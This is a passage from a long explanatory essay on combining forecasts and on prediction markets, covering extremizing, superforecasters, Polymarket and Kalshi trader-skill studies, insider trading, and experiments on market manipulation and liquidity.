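The formula is easier to understand in log odds, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because it just multiplies the log odds by *a*. A probability of 50% has log odds of zero. Log odds are also convenient because a forecaster can account for new evidence by addition. An observation that is twice as likely if the event is coming as if it isn't adds 0.69, whatever the forecaster's starting probability.

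Suppose three forecasters put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%, numbers Neyman uses for three weather models. Their log odds are −2.20, −1.10 and 0.85. If the third has the best record and gets half the weight, the combined log odds are

¼(−2.20) + ¼(−1.10) + ½(0.85) = −0.40

which is a 40% chance. The Good Judgment Project used an *a* of 1.5 for its ordinary teams. Multiplying −0.40 by 1.5 gives −0.60, or 35%.

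It isn't obvious that the forecast should have gone down, though. Extremizing away from 50% makes sense if people would have said 50% before they saw any evidence. Suppose that storms on this track have hit the city 10% of the time. The first forecaster has then only repeated the historical rate, while the other two have found reasons to think this storm is more dangerous. Neyman describes a version that pushes the forecast away from a starting point like this rate instead of from 50%. The combined forecast is 1.80 above the historical log odds of −2.20. Multiplying that gap by 1.5 gives 2.70, and adding the result to −2.20 gives 0.50, or 62%. A governor might well evacuate the city at 62% but not at 35%.

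Baron and colleagues chose 50% partly because some questions, such as which party will win an election, have no natural "yes". That choice is reasonable, but it makes the simple formula poorly suited to rare events.

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, which the sponsor usually has to guess. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) concludes that forecasts from close collaborators need little extremizing, while those from people with very different sources need a lot. Neyman reports that doubling the log odds worked well on one real data set. Baron and colleagues later found cases where the best multiplier *a* was below 1, presumably because the forecasters were far too confident. A critic in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that extremizing gives analysts one more number to tune to past data.

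Metaculus used to publish a second forecast that weighted forecasters by their track record and moved the result further from 50%. On questions that resolved in 2021, its Brier score was 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community forecast. Metaculus retired the second forecast in November 2024.

### Finding the superforecasters

The Good Judgment Project invited the top 2% of each group to become "superforecasters" the following season. Most worked in teams of 12 to 16, whose members could share information but still gave their own probabilities.

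Choosing the right people seems to have mattered more than the formula. In the fourth season, a simple average of forecasts from the 430 members of ordinary teams scored 0.228 on the project's version of the Brier score, which runs from 0 (best) to 2. The full set of adjustments improved this to 0.203. A simple average of the 139 superforecasters scored 0.166, and even two superforecaster teams, with 24 to 28 people between them, averaged 0.176. Some of the gain may have come from working alongside other very good forecasters. The project couldn't rule this out because it didn't put superforecasters in ordinary teams for comparison.

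Scores also help to identify skilled forecasters. Atanasov and colleagues found that ordinary forecasters' rankings from one season to the next had a correlation of 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in the project's play-money markets. In a market, one big bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's ranking for the season. But the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters when both later joined superforecaster teams, so markets can also be used to find skilled forecasters.

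### What else a sponsor gets

Nobody has to lose money in a poll, and the sponsor can run one for little money. The Good Judgment Project gave a $250 gift certificate ($150 in the first season) to anyone who made at least 25 forecasts in a season, regardless of accuracy. For 430 people and 136 questions, that comes to at most about $790 per question, excluding bonuses for returning forecasters and the cost of running the project.

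The forecasters still give up their time. The average superforecaster answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each, for a total of more than 470 in a season, and was paid a few hundred dollars. A poll this large depends on people who enjoy forecasting, much as a market depends on people who enjoy betting.

A poll's advantage is that the sponsor can ask these enthusiasts a dull question, and each can answer without waiting for somebody to take the other side. Nobody has to tie up money to answer a question about 2050, and the sponsor can give more weight to people with better records on questions that have already ended. It is much less clear that skill on short questions carries over to such distant ones. The median question in the tournament lasted 82 days, and Atanasov and colleagues say that long-term trends and rare events still need study.

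Polls also make it easier to collect forecasters' reasons. Metaculus sometimes pays prizes for useful comments, and members of the Good Judgment Project's teams could explain their thinking to each other. In a market, a trader who finds valuable information should buy before telling anyone. The blog Entropic Thoughts calls this adversarial side of markets one of their major flaws. But once traders have bought, they have a good reason to publish what they know, because they profit if others believe them.

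A company may care more about secrecy. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, said the company stopped one of its internal prediction markets partly because anyone who looked at the prices on sensitive questions became an insider. A sponsor can poll people without showing them the combined forecast.

### The market side's reply

Tetlock told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that in theory markets should "always win". Astral Codex Ten's *Prediction Market FAQ* argues that if a market were less accurate than the best public source over the long run, anyone could get rich by betting on that source's forecasts. The source could be a poll such as Metaculus, so a market should do at least as well as Metaculus because traders can read it.

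This argument is strong when the market is busy and the gap is large. It is weaker for a contract that settles in two years, because correcting an error of a few cents may earn a trader less than a savings account would. The argument also implies that the research came from the poll.

The more distinctive advantage of a market is that people can choose how much to stake. If 100 forecasters say 50% and a newcomer has excellent evidence for 99%, the newcomer raises a simple average to only 50.5% and doesn't move the median. In an LMSR market with a *b* of $1,000, the same person could push the price from 50% to 99% by risking about $3,900. A rich but misinformed trader could do the same, but anyone who knew better could then profit by trading against them.

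A market can benefit from a skilled newcomer's knowledge, whereas a poll can't give that person's forecasts much weight until they have a track record. The Good Judgment Project tuned its fourth-season formula for combining forecasts on data from the previous three seasons. A sponsor with a new panel and an urgent question can use only a simple average or median.

Markets should also react faster than polls. One trader who sees the news can move the price, but a poll's median moves only when enough people revise their forecasts. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2014) found in *Probability Aggregation in Time-Series* that experts updated their forecasts very infrequently. Using only the latest forecasts helps, but it discards most of the others.

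Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a different objection to Metaculus, raised by the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo. They accepted that its scoring rule was proper, but argued that it gave people the wrong incentives about which questions to answer and how hard to work on them. On many questions at the time, even the worst possible forecast gained points. Metaculus has since replaced those points, and the scores it mainly uses to compare forecasters now add up to zero on each question. But forecasters still can't stake ten times as much on the question they know most about.

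### One scoring rule, paid in turn

Scored forecasts and prediction markets are more alike than this argument suggests, because Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR) is itself a proper scoring rule. People take turns updating a shared forecast, and each receives only the difference between their score and the previous person's.

Suppose a sponsor pays $1,000 times the improvement in logarithmic score over a starting forecast of 50%. Ten people say 70%, and the event happens. If the sponsor scores them separately, each earns about $336, for a total of $3,365. If they instead take turns updating a shared forecast, the first earns about $336 and the other nine earn nothing because they left the forecast unchanged.

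Taking turns also lets forecasters combine their information themselves, so the sponsor doesn't need a formula to extremize the combined forecast. In Neyman's coin example, the first forecaster sees heads and moves the forecast from one half to two thirds. The second sees a different flip, also heads, infers from the first report what the other person saw, and moves the forecast to three quarters. The second forecaster has to know that the flips were different, but can more easily find out than a sponsor who collects the forecasts separately and sees only two identical numbers.

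At the same $1,000 rate, before either flip, the first forecaster can expect to earn $57 and the second $31, which rewards being quick. The sponsor expects to pay about $87 in total. Scoring the two forecasters separately would raise that to $113, and the sponsor would still have to guess whether they had seen the same flip.

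## Who sets the price in real markets

Prediction polls give extra weight to people who have forecast well before, but in a market good forecasters gain influence only by trading. If the theory about noise traders is right, a minority of traders should correct everyone else's errors and profit from their losses. Economists can test this when they can see each person's trades, as they could in the early Iowa markets and now can on Polymarket, which records every trade on a public blockchain.

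### Partisans and marginal traders

In *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* (1992), Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues studied the Iowa market on the 1988 US presidential election. Its contracts paid in proportion to each candidate's share of the vote, and Whelan and colleagues note that its forecasts of those shares beat the opinion polls. Yet the typical trader was biased. Supporters of George H. W. Bush and those of Michael Dukakis each tended to buy their own candidate's contracts and to think he had won the debates.

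Forsythe and colleagues argued that a small group of "marginal traders", rather than the average trader, sets the price, however biased everyone else may be. This is the marginal-trader hypothesis. They defined marginal traders as those who posted limit orders close to the market price, about one trader in ten. These traders invested more and earned better returns than the rest, and their politics had little effect on how they traded.

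Suppose a Bush contract is worth 53 cents. Bush's supporters would pay up to 60 cents for it, and Dukakis's supporters would sell at anything above 45. A neutral trader offers to buy at 52 and sell at 54. A Bush supporter takes the best offer available and pays 54, while a Dukakis supporter sells at 52. The price stays within a cent of the contract's value, even though nearly everyone trading misjudges that value. But if many more Bush supporters than Dukakis supporters trade, the neutral trader builds up a large bet against Bush and can hold the price there only until the trader's money runs out.

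An accurate price doesn't prove that this happened in Iowa. The two sides' errors might have cancelled out without anyone's help. The evidence is also somewhat circular, because people who kept posting offers near a price that turned out to be accurate were bound to look sensible. Siemroth reports that long after the 1988 election, Berg and Rietz still called it "something of a mystery" how prediction markets become efficient.

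Oliven and Rietz (2004), in *Suckers Are Born but Markets Are Made*, looked instead at mistakes that can be recognized without knowing who will win. Traders in the Iowa markets could buy a complete set of contracts, one on each outcome, for a dollar. Suppose a contract on one of two candidates costs 62 cents and the other sells for 40. A trader who buys the set and sells the second contract gets the first for 60 cents, so paying 62 wastes 2 cents whoever wins. Traders who accepted standing offers made such mistakes much more often than traders who posted offers. This is better evidence for the hypothesis because it doesn't depend on the election result.

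Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, looked for partisans among Kalshi's traders in the 2024 presidential election. People's trades did not match the politics of the places where they live, although they should have if people were betting on the candidate they wanted to win. Casual traders also did not lean toward Donald Trump, although that was the expected result given the kind of people who use Kalshi. Among people with more than 100 trades, the direction of trading, weighted by dollars, did not differ significantly by partisanship, sex or age. Most of that money came from people who traded on both sides.

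That fits the marginal-trader hypothesis, but it doesn't show that anyone on Kalshi worked out who was likely to win. Kalshi's price closely followed prices at bookmakers, on Polymarket and on Betfair, a British betting exchange. If "yes" costs 52 cents on Kalshi and "no" costs 46 on Polymarket, a trader can buy both for 98 cents and collect a dollar. Such trades keep the two prices close, and the trader needs no opinion about the election.

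*Price Discovery Across Political Prediction Markets* (Aktuğ and Torul, 2026) compared nine betting platforms during that election. It used information shares, which estimate how much of the lasting movement in a common price starts on each platform. Polymarket and Betfair together accounted for nearly 85%. Polymarket led over five-minute intervals and Betfair over hourly ones. So an exchange can have an accurate price even if its own traders do no research, as long as somebody copies prices from an exchange where traders do.

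### Telling skill from luck

The largest test of the idea is a 2026 working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung. They examined Polymarket trades from 2023 to 2025. According to The Jerusalem Post, 1.72 million accounts traded a total of $13.76 billion on 98,906 events.

Profit alone is a poor measure of skill. At even odds, someone who wins a single $10,000 bet makes $10,000, while someone who wins 60 of 100 bets of $100 makes only $2,000. But a person who chose sides by tossing a coin would win the single bet half the time, and would win at least 60 of the 100 only about 3% of the time.

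The four economists used a sign-randomization test, which applies this reasoning to each account's whole history. The test randomly reverses the direction of trades, calculates what the account would have earned, and repeats this 10,000 times. An account counts as skilled if its real profit is too high for random choices to explain. LeCompte reports in *Wisdom of a Few?* that the sample covered accounts with at least ten trades and that the economists put market makers, about 0.1% of accounts, in a separate group.

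Only 3.14% of accounts, or roughly 54,000, passed. Among the accounts with the biggest profits, only 12% did. Testing this many accounts is bound to turn up some lucky ones, so results from a separate sample of events are better evidence. In that sample, 44% of the skilled accounts qualified again, compared with about 10% of mutual funds in a similar test. About 60% of the winners the test had classed as lucky lost money on the new events.

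The skilled accounts also seem to move prices in the right direction. Their buying and selling, together with the market makers', predicted the next price change and the final outcome. Prices were closer to the outcome when this minority did more of the trading, though that could partly be because skilled traders choose markets where good information is available. Gomez-Cram writes in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?* that the majority do most of the trading without improving accuracy, and that their losses fund the minority.

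Those losses also fund other people. About 67% of accounts lost money. Skilled traders and market makers received a little over 30% of the gains, so nearly 70% must have gone to the remaining 30% of accounts, whose profits the test couldn't distinguish from luck.

The true share could be higher, because the test works poorly for people who trade rarely. Someone who spends three months studying one election and bets on it once could be the best-informed trader in the market, but a single win isn't enough evidence to show that with any statistical test.

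It could also be lower if the question is how much the losers pay for research, because a trader can pass the test without doing any research. The Jerusalem Post reports that Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum co-founder who worries about markets that depend on mistaken traders, made $70,000 on Polymarket by betting $440,000 against events he considered absurdly unlikely. Such bets correct prices that are too high, and anyone who made them consistently would probably count as skilled. But a trader can make them by knowing how the crowd behaves, with hardly any knowledge of the events.

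### Experience and losses

If losing traders learned from their mistakes or gave up, the skilled minority would eventually have nobody to win money from. There is little sign of that so far. Pew Research Center looked at the 11% of Polymarket users who made at least 1,000 trades in a six-week period. They traded on 39 of the 42 days on average, and the typical trader lost about $140. A third lost more than $1,000, and 27% gained a similar amount.

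*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on Polymarket, found that people who bought long shots repeatedly earned about the same as other buyers of long shots, so the losses on cheap contracts weren't confined to inexperienced accounts. Repeat buyers may enjoy holding these contracts, which wouldn't be a mistake that experience would correct, or the sellers may know more than they do. Neither could be observed in the paper's data.

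Active traders are not always the informed ones. Marginal traders in Iowa were more active than average, but on Polymarket many of the most active traders lose money, and their losses help pay for the information everyone else gets.

### Posting offers and accepting them

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion. The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits.

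This concentration of profits is weak evidence of skill. Almost half of the two million accounts active since early 2025 made or lost less than $10, according to The Edge Singapore. When most people bet small amounts and a few bet very large ones, a few big accounts will take most of the profits even if everybody is guessing. Akey and colleagues found that users who did well one month tended to do slightly better the next, but warned that this might reflect which users kept trading rather than skill. That is weaker than the 44% persistence in the other paper, though the two findings aren't directly comparable, because Akey and colleagues followed monthly results and the other paper tested whether a trader's choices beat random ones.

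Successful users mostly posted limit orders, while unsuccessful ones used market orders to accept offers that others had posted.

Suppose a contract is worth 60 cents, the last trade was at 59, and the best standing offers are to buy at 57 and sell at 61. An impatient trader who correctly thinks 59 is too low pays 61 and loses a cent on average. A patient one who posts an offer to buy at 58 makes 2 cents on average if somebody accepts it. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (2026), reports that roughly one loser in five was right about the direction but lost money by trading at bad prices.

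To profit from posting offers, however, traders have to know roughly what the contract is worth and cancel their offers quickly when that changes. Evidence from stock markets is mixed. Whelan and colleagues cite a study of the Taiwan Stock Exchange in which individual investors made short-run profits on patient orders and lost on aggressive ones. They also cite a study of the Helsinki exchange in which market orders did better around earnings announcements, when old offers were suddenly mispriced.

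Whelan and colleagues examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. Their data show which side of each trade posted the offer (the maker) and which accepted it (the taker). Makers' average return was −9.6% and takers' was −31.5%, after fees, which only takers paid at the time.

Both sides can have large average losses, even though one side's loss is the other's gain, because these averages count every contract equally, however little it cost. In the earlier example, a long shot sells for 5 cents and is worth 3. The "yes" buyer loses 40% and the "no" buyer makes 2.1%, for an average of about −19%, although the "no" buyer gains exactly the 2 cents that the "yes" buyer loses. Makers could therefore have a negative average return and still take money from takers overall.

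Buyers of contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% on average, and takers bought more of these contracts than makers did. Makers who bought contracts costing 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. The standard deviation of that return was 33%, a lot of risk for a single bet, but spreading the same money evenly across 400 unrelated contracts would cut it to about 1.7%.

The paper explains this pattern with a model in which people with extreme opinions accept an offer at once because they expect a large profit, while people with more moderate opinions, the makers, post an offer and wait. This is close to the marginal-trader hypothesis, except that the makers must be somewhat biased too. In the data, makers lost money on cheap contracts as well, where they would have earned their best returns if beliefs were right on average.

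The required bias is small. In the version that fits the data, people on average put the chance of an event at about 9% when the true chance is 5%, and individual opinions differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. Whelan and colleagues suggest several reasons why competition had not removed the error, including that the markets were tiny (the median contract attracted $8,982) and that traders may not have known about the error. The bias looked weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. Many professional firms have since entered, so the makers on Kalshi today may share less of the crowd's error.

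### Whether the skill is in forecasting

Joshua Della Vedova of the University of San Diego thinks traders who make their money by posting offers at good prices mostly don't forecast. Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?* summarizes the main result of his paper, subtitled "Execution, not Information", as almost no connection between forecasting skill and execution skill. Traders who were right more often did not make more money, because they usually bought after the price had moved.

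But being right often is a poor measure of forecasting skill in a market. A trader who pays 95 cents for contracts worth 94 will be right 94% of the time and still lose money, while one who pays 40 cents for contracts worth 45 will be wrong more often than not and earn 12.5% on average. The second trader is the better forecaster here because they know something the price doesn't yet reflect. Della Vedova's result is good evidence that picking winners isn't enough to make a profit, but much weaker evidence that information doesn't help traders profit.

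Forecasting and execution are also hard to separate in an order book. When news arrives, makers can cancel their offers and post new ones, so the price can move before anybody trades. A maker who does this well is forecasting, even if the profit is a cent or two of spread on each of thousands of small trades.

Market makers differ in how much forecasting they do, and many are now programs. A Bloomberg News analysis, republished in MyToken's *The House Always Wins*, found that most of the winners' profits on Polymarket since the start of 2025 went to a tiny share of accounts that appeared to be automated. Everyone else lost a combined $131 million. More than 100,000 accounts lost at least $1,000, almost twice as many as made that much. Quantpedia notes that the bots in Della Vedova's data behaved more like market makers than like people betting on an outcome.

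The skilled traders studied by Gómez-Cram and colleagues use methods that a program can also carry out. According to *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), the abstract of a seminar at the International Association for Quantitative Finance (IAQF), they react to public news when it arrives, bet against the crowd's mistakes, and remove inconsistencies between prices, such as two opposite contracts that together cost less than a dollar.

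These activities improve prices, but some matter more than others to a person who wants a forecast. If contracts on five candidates add up to 110 cents, at least one of the prices is too high, and whoever sells the contracts helps everyone who reads the prices. If a bot responds to a goal or a central bank announcement half a second before the next bot, the price is more accurate for half a second. The two bots may earn the same amount from slower traders. According to the argument for noise traders, the winnings pay for finding out things that the public wouldn't have known soon anyway. None of these studies measured how much of the winnings does so.

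### Insiders

Prices could also be accurate because some traders already know the answer. A US soldier has been charged over bets on Nicolás Maduro's capture, and a Google employee over bets on search rankings, which suggests that such people do trade. Polymarket's records are public, so several groups have tried to count these traders.

The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) found that 52% of long-shot bets in military markets won, though such bets should win much less than half the time if the odds are fair. In August, the group's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* sorted 12,355 accounts that had made long-shot bets. It labeled 556 of them possible insiders and 760 bots, and counted 152 suspicious accounts in military markets.

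These patterns don't prove insider trading. Someone who watches military flights or reads local news closely could also do well on long shots, and a search for accounts that won unlikely bets will always find some that were just lucky. Such a search can also miss insiders who bet modestly or spread their bets over several accounts.

Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 possible insiders, about one account in 900, according to TodayOnChain. Stephanie reported in *Polymarket’s “smart money” is just 3% of users, study finds* that these accounts moved prices faster than other traders did, but only in isolated events. Akey and colleagues examined the most successful accounts and concluded that insider trading was unlikely to explain the largest winners.

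So insiders probably don't explain why Polymarket is accurate in general. But that conclusion rests on an average over tens of thousands of events, and much of the trading is on sport and cryptocurrency prices. In a market on a military strike, a handful of insiders could supply most of the information in the price, and a government is more likely to want forecasts of military strikes than of sports results.

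An insider's trade makes the price more accurate at the time, but it can also discourage research. Take the one-round market described earlier, with noise of 10,000 contracts and research costs of $250. It supports three researchers, who earn $289 each before costs. If an insider who already has the same information joins them, each of the four earns $200, which is less than the research costs, so one researcher has to leave. The market again has three informed traders, and the price is exactly as accurate as before. A real insider usually knows more than research could reveal, so their trade does make the price more accurate. But people who expect insiders to trade may stop researching the question at all, and then the price will be less accurate until an insider trades.

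A leak that moves the price an hour before an announcement gives the public one hour's notice, but it may also alert an enemy. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that if speculators can spot an insider's bets and copy them in real time, armies and intelligence agencies can spot them too.

Macey and Enriques, in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (2026), argue that the law should protect informed trading in prediction markets because the information in prices is these markets' main benefit to society. They would ban contracts that give traders a reason to change the outcome. French authorities are investigating whether someone tampered with an airport temperature sensor using a hair dryer and then collected on weather contracts, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders*. If so, the trader learned nothing about the weather and made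 the official temperature record less accurate.

The distinction is sensible, but it isn't enough to decide what to do about the soldier. An informed trader can make the price more accurate while breaking a promise to an employer or putting lives at risk. Those harms fall on people outside the market, so a more accurate price doesn't make up for them.

### Whether this is still the wisdom of crowds

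Gómez-Cram and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the wisdom of crowds. In the version they challenge, each person knows a little, their errors cancel out, and the average estimate is more accurate than almost any individual's. If most traders' buying and selling adds no information, this averaging can't be why Polymarket's prices are accurate.

The result is less surprising in light of the theory of noise traders. Advisor Perspectives (2026) describes it as a restatement of the economist Fischer Black's argument that people who mistake noise for information make markets possible. That seems right about the mechanism, but the article goes too far in suggesting that the other 97% of accounts pay for the accuracy, since about 30% of accounts made money without passing the test.

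Traders can also contribute information without profiting from it. Palan, Huber and Senninger (2019) ran an experiment in which participants knew different subsets of the information needed to calculate an asset's value. Prices in a continuous market were clearly more accurate than the mean or median of the participants' forecasts, yet only the best-informed participants benefited from what they knew. Counting the traders who made money can therefore miss some who had useful information. The Polymarket study avoids part of this problem by testing both whether trades make a profit and whether they predict later prices. But the majority's trades could still contain small pieces of information that these tests can't detect among so many mistakes.

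The minority is itself a fairly large crowd. The Good Judgment Project got its best results from 139 superforecasters, and Polymarket has about 54,000 skilled accounts, though some people own several accounts and only a small fraction of the accounts trade in any one market. The results don't show that one expert could replace these groups. Their members may disagree, specialize in different subjects and correct each other's errors, much as believers in crowds thought everyone did.

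A poll can improve its accuracy by dropping its weaker forecasters, as the Good Judgment Project in effect did. A market like Polymarket cannot easily do the same, because its stronger forecasters make their money from the weaker ones' losses.

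## Whether more noise, liquidity or subsidy makes prices more accurate

The arguments for noise traders and for subsidies both depend on the claim that giving informed traders more to win makes prices more accurate. Skilled traders on Polymarket profit from other people's mistakes, but that doesn't show that prices would be less accurate if people made fewer mistakes. Testing the claim requires changing the money at stake while keeping the question the same, which is hard to do outside a laboratory.

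### Why busy markets prove little

Comparing heavily traded markets with quiet ones can mislead about whether money improves accuracy. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* gives Kalshi's figures for the last month of the 2024 presidential campaign. The two main contracts on the national result attracted $168 million in purchases and had an average Brier score of 0.185 (lower is better). The 56 contests for individual states and districts attracted $48 million in total, less than $1 million each, and scored 0.041. The markets with more money therefore appear much less accurate.

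The explanation is that most states were never in doubt. A market that gives the favorite in a safe state a 98% chance scores 0.0004 when the favorite wins, and setting that price takes no research. In the seven battleground states, where the outcome was uncertain, Kalshi scored 0.182, almost the same as in the national race.

Timing can create the opposite illusion, that more trading makes prices more accurate. Of the $338 million that people spent on Kalshi's election contracts in that month, 63% came in the final five days. Whelan and colleagues found that Kalshi's prices also become more accurate as a market approaches closing. Volume and accuracy would rise together like this even if the extra money contributed nothing, because there is less left to learn near the close.

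Comparisons between exchanges have similar problems. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 political markets from the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of markets on PredictIt, a small exchange that caps each trader's stake, predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. But these percentages cover every active political market on each exchange, so they are probably based on different sets of questions. PredictIt, for instance, listed only two of the seven battleground states.

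Their results on identical contracts are more informative. Prices for the same contract differed across exchanges, and opportunities to profit from the differences peaked in the final two weeks, when a lot of new money was arriving. If more trading always made prices more efficient, those gaps should have shrunk.

### Experiments with paid manipulators

In a laboratory, the experimenter hands out the information and can therefore calculate what the price should be. Hanson, Oprea and Porter did this in *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market* (2006), with 96 students in eight sessions. The students traded an asset with three possible values. Half of them learned one of the two values it would not have, and the other half learned the second, so their combined information identified the actual value. In the treatment sessions, half the traders also earned a bonus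 that grew with the median price, which gave them a reason to push the price up.

These manipulators did no measurable harm, because the other traders knew which way they wanted to push prices and allowed for it. Accuracy didn't improve significantly either. Prices reflected the traders' combined information poorly with or without manipulation, so the experiment isn't a very demanding test of whether manipulators can make prices less accurate.

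Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, interpret the sessions without manipulators more favorably, as confirming that such markets can identify the right value. They also describe a follow-up by Oprea and colleagues in which manipulators tried to get onlookers to guess a particular answer. The other traders could not know which answer that was, yet neither the prices nor the onlookers' guesses became less accurate.

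Deck and colleagues suspected that the manipulators in both experiments had too little reason to try. Each manipulator paid for any manipulation out of their own trading profits, while the benefit went to all the manipulators, so each would have preferred to leave it to the others. Deck and colleagues designed their own experiment to favor the manipulator.

Eight traders bought and sold a contract worth 100 units of laboratory money if an event called "Black" happened and nothing if it didn't. Each received a private clue that was right two-thirds of the time. A clue for Black doubled the odds of Black and a clue against it halved them, so if six of the eight clues pointed to Black, the combined odds were 16 to 1 and the right price was 94. Onlookers who had no clues watched the trading and divided a budget between the two outcomes.

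Traders started each round with 300 units in the basic session and 450 in the second. In the third, they again had 300, but in 16 of the 20 rounds a manipulator joined them with 1,200 units, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew the outcome in advance, earned nothing from trading, and was paid according to how much the onlookers put on the wrong outcome.

| Session | Units of money in the market | Correlation between average price and right price | Correlation between onlookers' bets and right price |
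|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 2,400 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Extra cash | 3,600 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Manipulator | 3,600 when active | 0.02 | −0.37 to 0.08 |

When a manipulator was present, onlookers could learn essentially nothing from prices. Those with no previous experience did worse than if they had ignored the market, because their bets were negatively correlated with the outcomes.

The manipulators in this experiment were unusual, which limits how far it refutes the idea that manipulators help. In theory, a manipulator improves the price by losing money that others can win. These manipulators made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they took part, while ordinary traders lost an average of 9% of their starting money, so nobody stood to gain by opposing them. The manipulators could profit because they knew the answer, as a terrorist planning an attack would but a candidate betting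 on their own election would not. The experiment is therefore a good warning about markets on events that somebody controls, but much weaker evidence about other markets.

The experiment was also small. It had one session of each type, with the same eight people trading in all 20 rounds, so the third group may just have been worse at trading.

Manipulation distorted the standing offers less than the prices. Manipulators took part in 57% of trades but posted only 22% of the bids and offers, so the balance between other people's offers to buy and to sell still carried some information. The onlookers who earned the most in the third session watched that balance and ignored prices. A manipulator who knew that people were watching the order book would presumably post false offers too.

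A bigger limitation of all these experiments is that participants got their information free and could not buy more or bring in a better-informed friend. The experiments could therefore test whether traders see through manipulation, but not whether noise leads to more research by making it more profitable.

### Random trades on Manifold

Traders on a real site can look for more information if they think it's worthwhile. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, used the huge number of questions on Manifold, the play-money site, to run an experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they randomly assigned each of 817 markets to one of three groups. In one group they bought "yes" until the price had risen by 5 percentage points, in another they bought "no" until it had fallen by 5, and in the third they did nothing.

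Their trades carried no information, so an efficient market should have erased their effect on prices. The gap between the "yes" and "no" groups fell from 10 points to 7.5 after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Most of that narrowing came in the first week.

Earlier evidence had pointed the other way. Deck and colleagues quote a historical survey by Rhode and Strumpf, who found that almost every attempted attack on political markets moved prices, but that prices quickly returned to about their earlier level. In historical cases, however, nobody knows where the price would have gone without the attack. Random assignment solves that problem, since the markets in the other groups show where prices go without one.

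The small reward for undoing a push explains much of the persistence. Rasooly and Rozzi skipped any market where a 5-point push would have cost more than 200 mana, Manifold's currency. That amount was then worth $2 in donations to charity. Under Manifold's pricing formula, someone who spent 200 mana pushing a price from 50% to 55% would expect to lose about 10 mana if 50% was right. A trader who undid the push could therefore expect to gain only about 10 cents' worth of donations.

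Traders may also have believed the new price. Rasooly and Rozzi simulated a market with 11 traders whose opinions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%. When no trader changed their opinion, only about 40% of a 5-point push to the price disappeared, because the traders disliked risk and had too little money to bet enough to undo it completely. Even less of the push disappeared when traders also took the price as evidence and moved their opinions toward it.

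Prices recovered more in more active markets. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the push had disappeared after a week, compared with 17% in the others. Where somebody had traded in the previous 24 hours, about half had disappeared, compared with 19% elsewhere. Prices also recovered more when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, which gave traders a reference besides the market price.

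Only the result for recent trading is statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these comparisons is itself an experiment. Rasooly and Rozzi randomized their trades but not the number of people in a market. A question with 100 traders may be one on which everybody has a firm opinion, which makes a false price easier to spot. The results are consistent with liquidity protecting prices, but they don't show that adding liquidity to a quiet market would have the same effect.

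Using real money made little difference. For a few months, Manifold ran parallel markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at nearly one to one. Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices in 110 of these markets up or down by 4 points, at an average cost of $15.72. At that cost, undoing a push away from 50% was worth about 60 cents to a trader. Prices again only partly recovered over six days. The recovery seemed faster than in the main experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure. Among markets with recent trading, the two currencies gave similar results.

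Because the pushes were random in direction, they worsened the average Brier score by the square of their size, or 0.0025 at first and less as prices recovered. That is a small loss of accuracy from a single trade. But a manipulator could trade repeatedly in the same direction, and Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate what such a person could achieve.

The experiment addresses only half of the argument about noise traders. Hanson's claim is about manipulation that traders expect, and nobody on Manifold expected two economists to place random bets. Testing his claim would require announcing in advance that someone was going to lose serious money in certain markets, then checking whether prices in those markets were more accurate than in others.

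### When TradeSports changed its rules

Liquidity and noise usually increase together, since market makers can quote better prices when more of their customers are guessing. In *Is Liquidity Related to Prediction Market Efficiency?* (2007), Paul Tetlock, who built the rainfall model with Hahn, examined whether liquid markets were more accurate on the TradeSports exchange. He used a program to record the order books about every half hour from March 2003 to October 2006. He kept only contracts on one-day events, such as whether a team would win a baseball game or whether the Dow Jones index would close at least 50 points up.

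Prices were well calibrated overall. On a contract paying $1, sports long shots were overpriced by about 1.2 cents, which could have been chance, and financial contracts priced above 40 cents were underpriced by about 2.2 cents.

These errors were no smaller in the most liquid markets, which suggests that liquidity did not improve calibration. Tetlock measured liquidity by the spread, the number of contracts on offer and the volume of trading, separately for sport and finance. In five of those six comparisons, the favourite-longshot bias was larger in the more liquid half, though often not significantly. The size of the bias depended a lot on the measure. In financial contracts, it exceeded 6 cents in those with the narrowest spreads and was absent in those with the most contracts on offer.

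He also found that prices in liquid markets moved more slowly toward the final outcome. Taken alone, this could be another correlation without causation. Market makers withdraw their offers when they expect news, so a market can become illiquid just before its price becomes more accurate.

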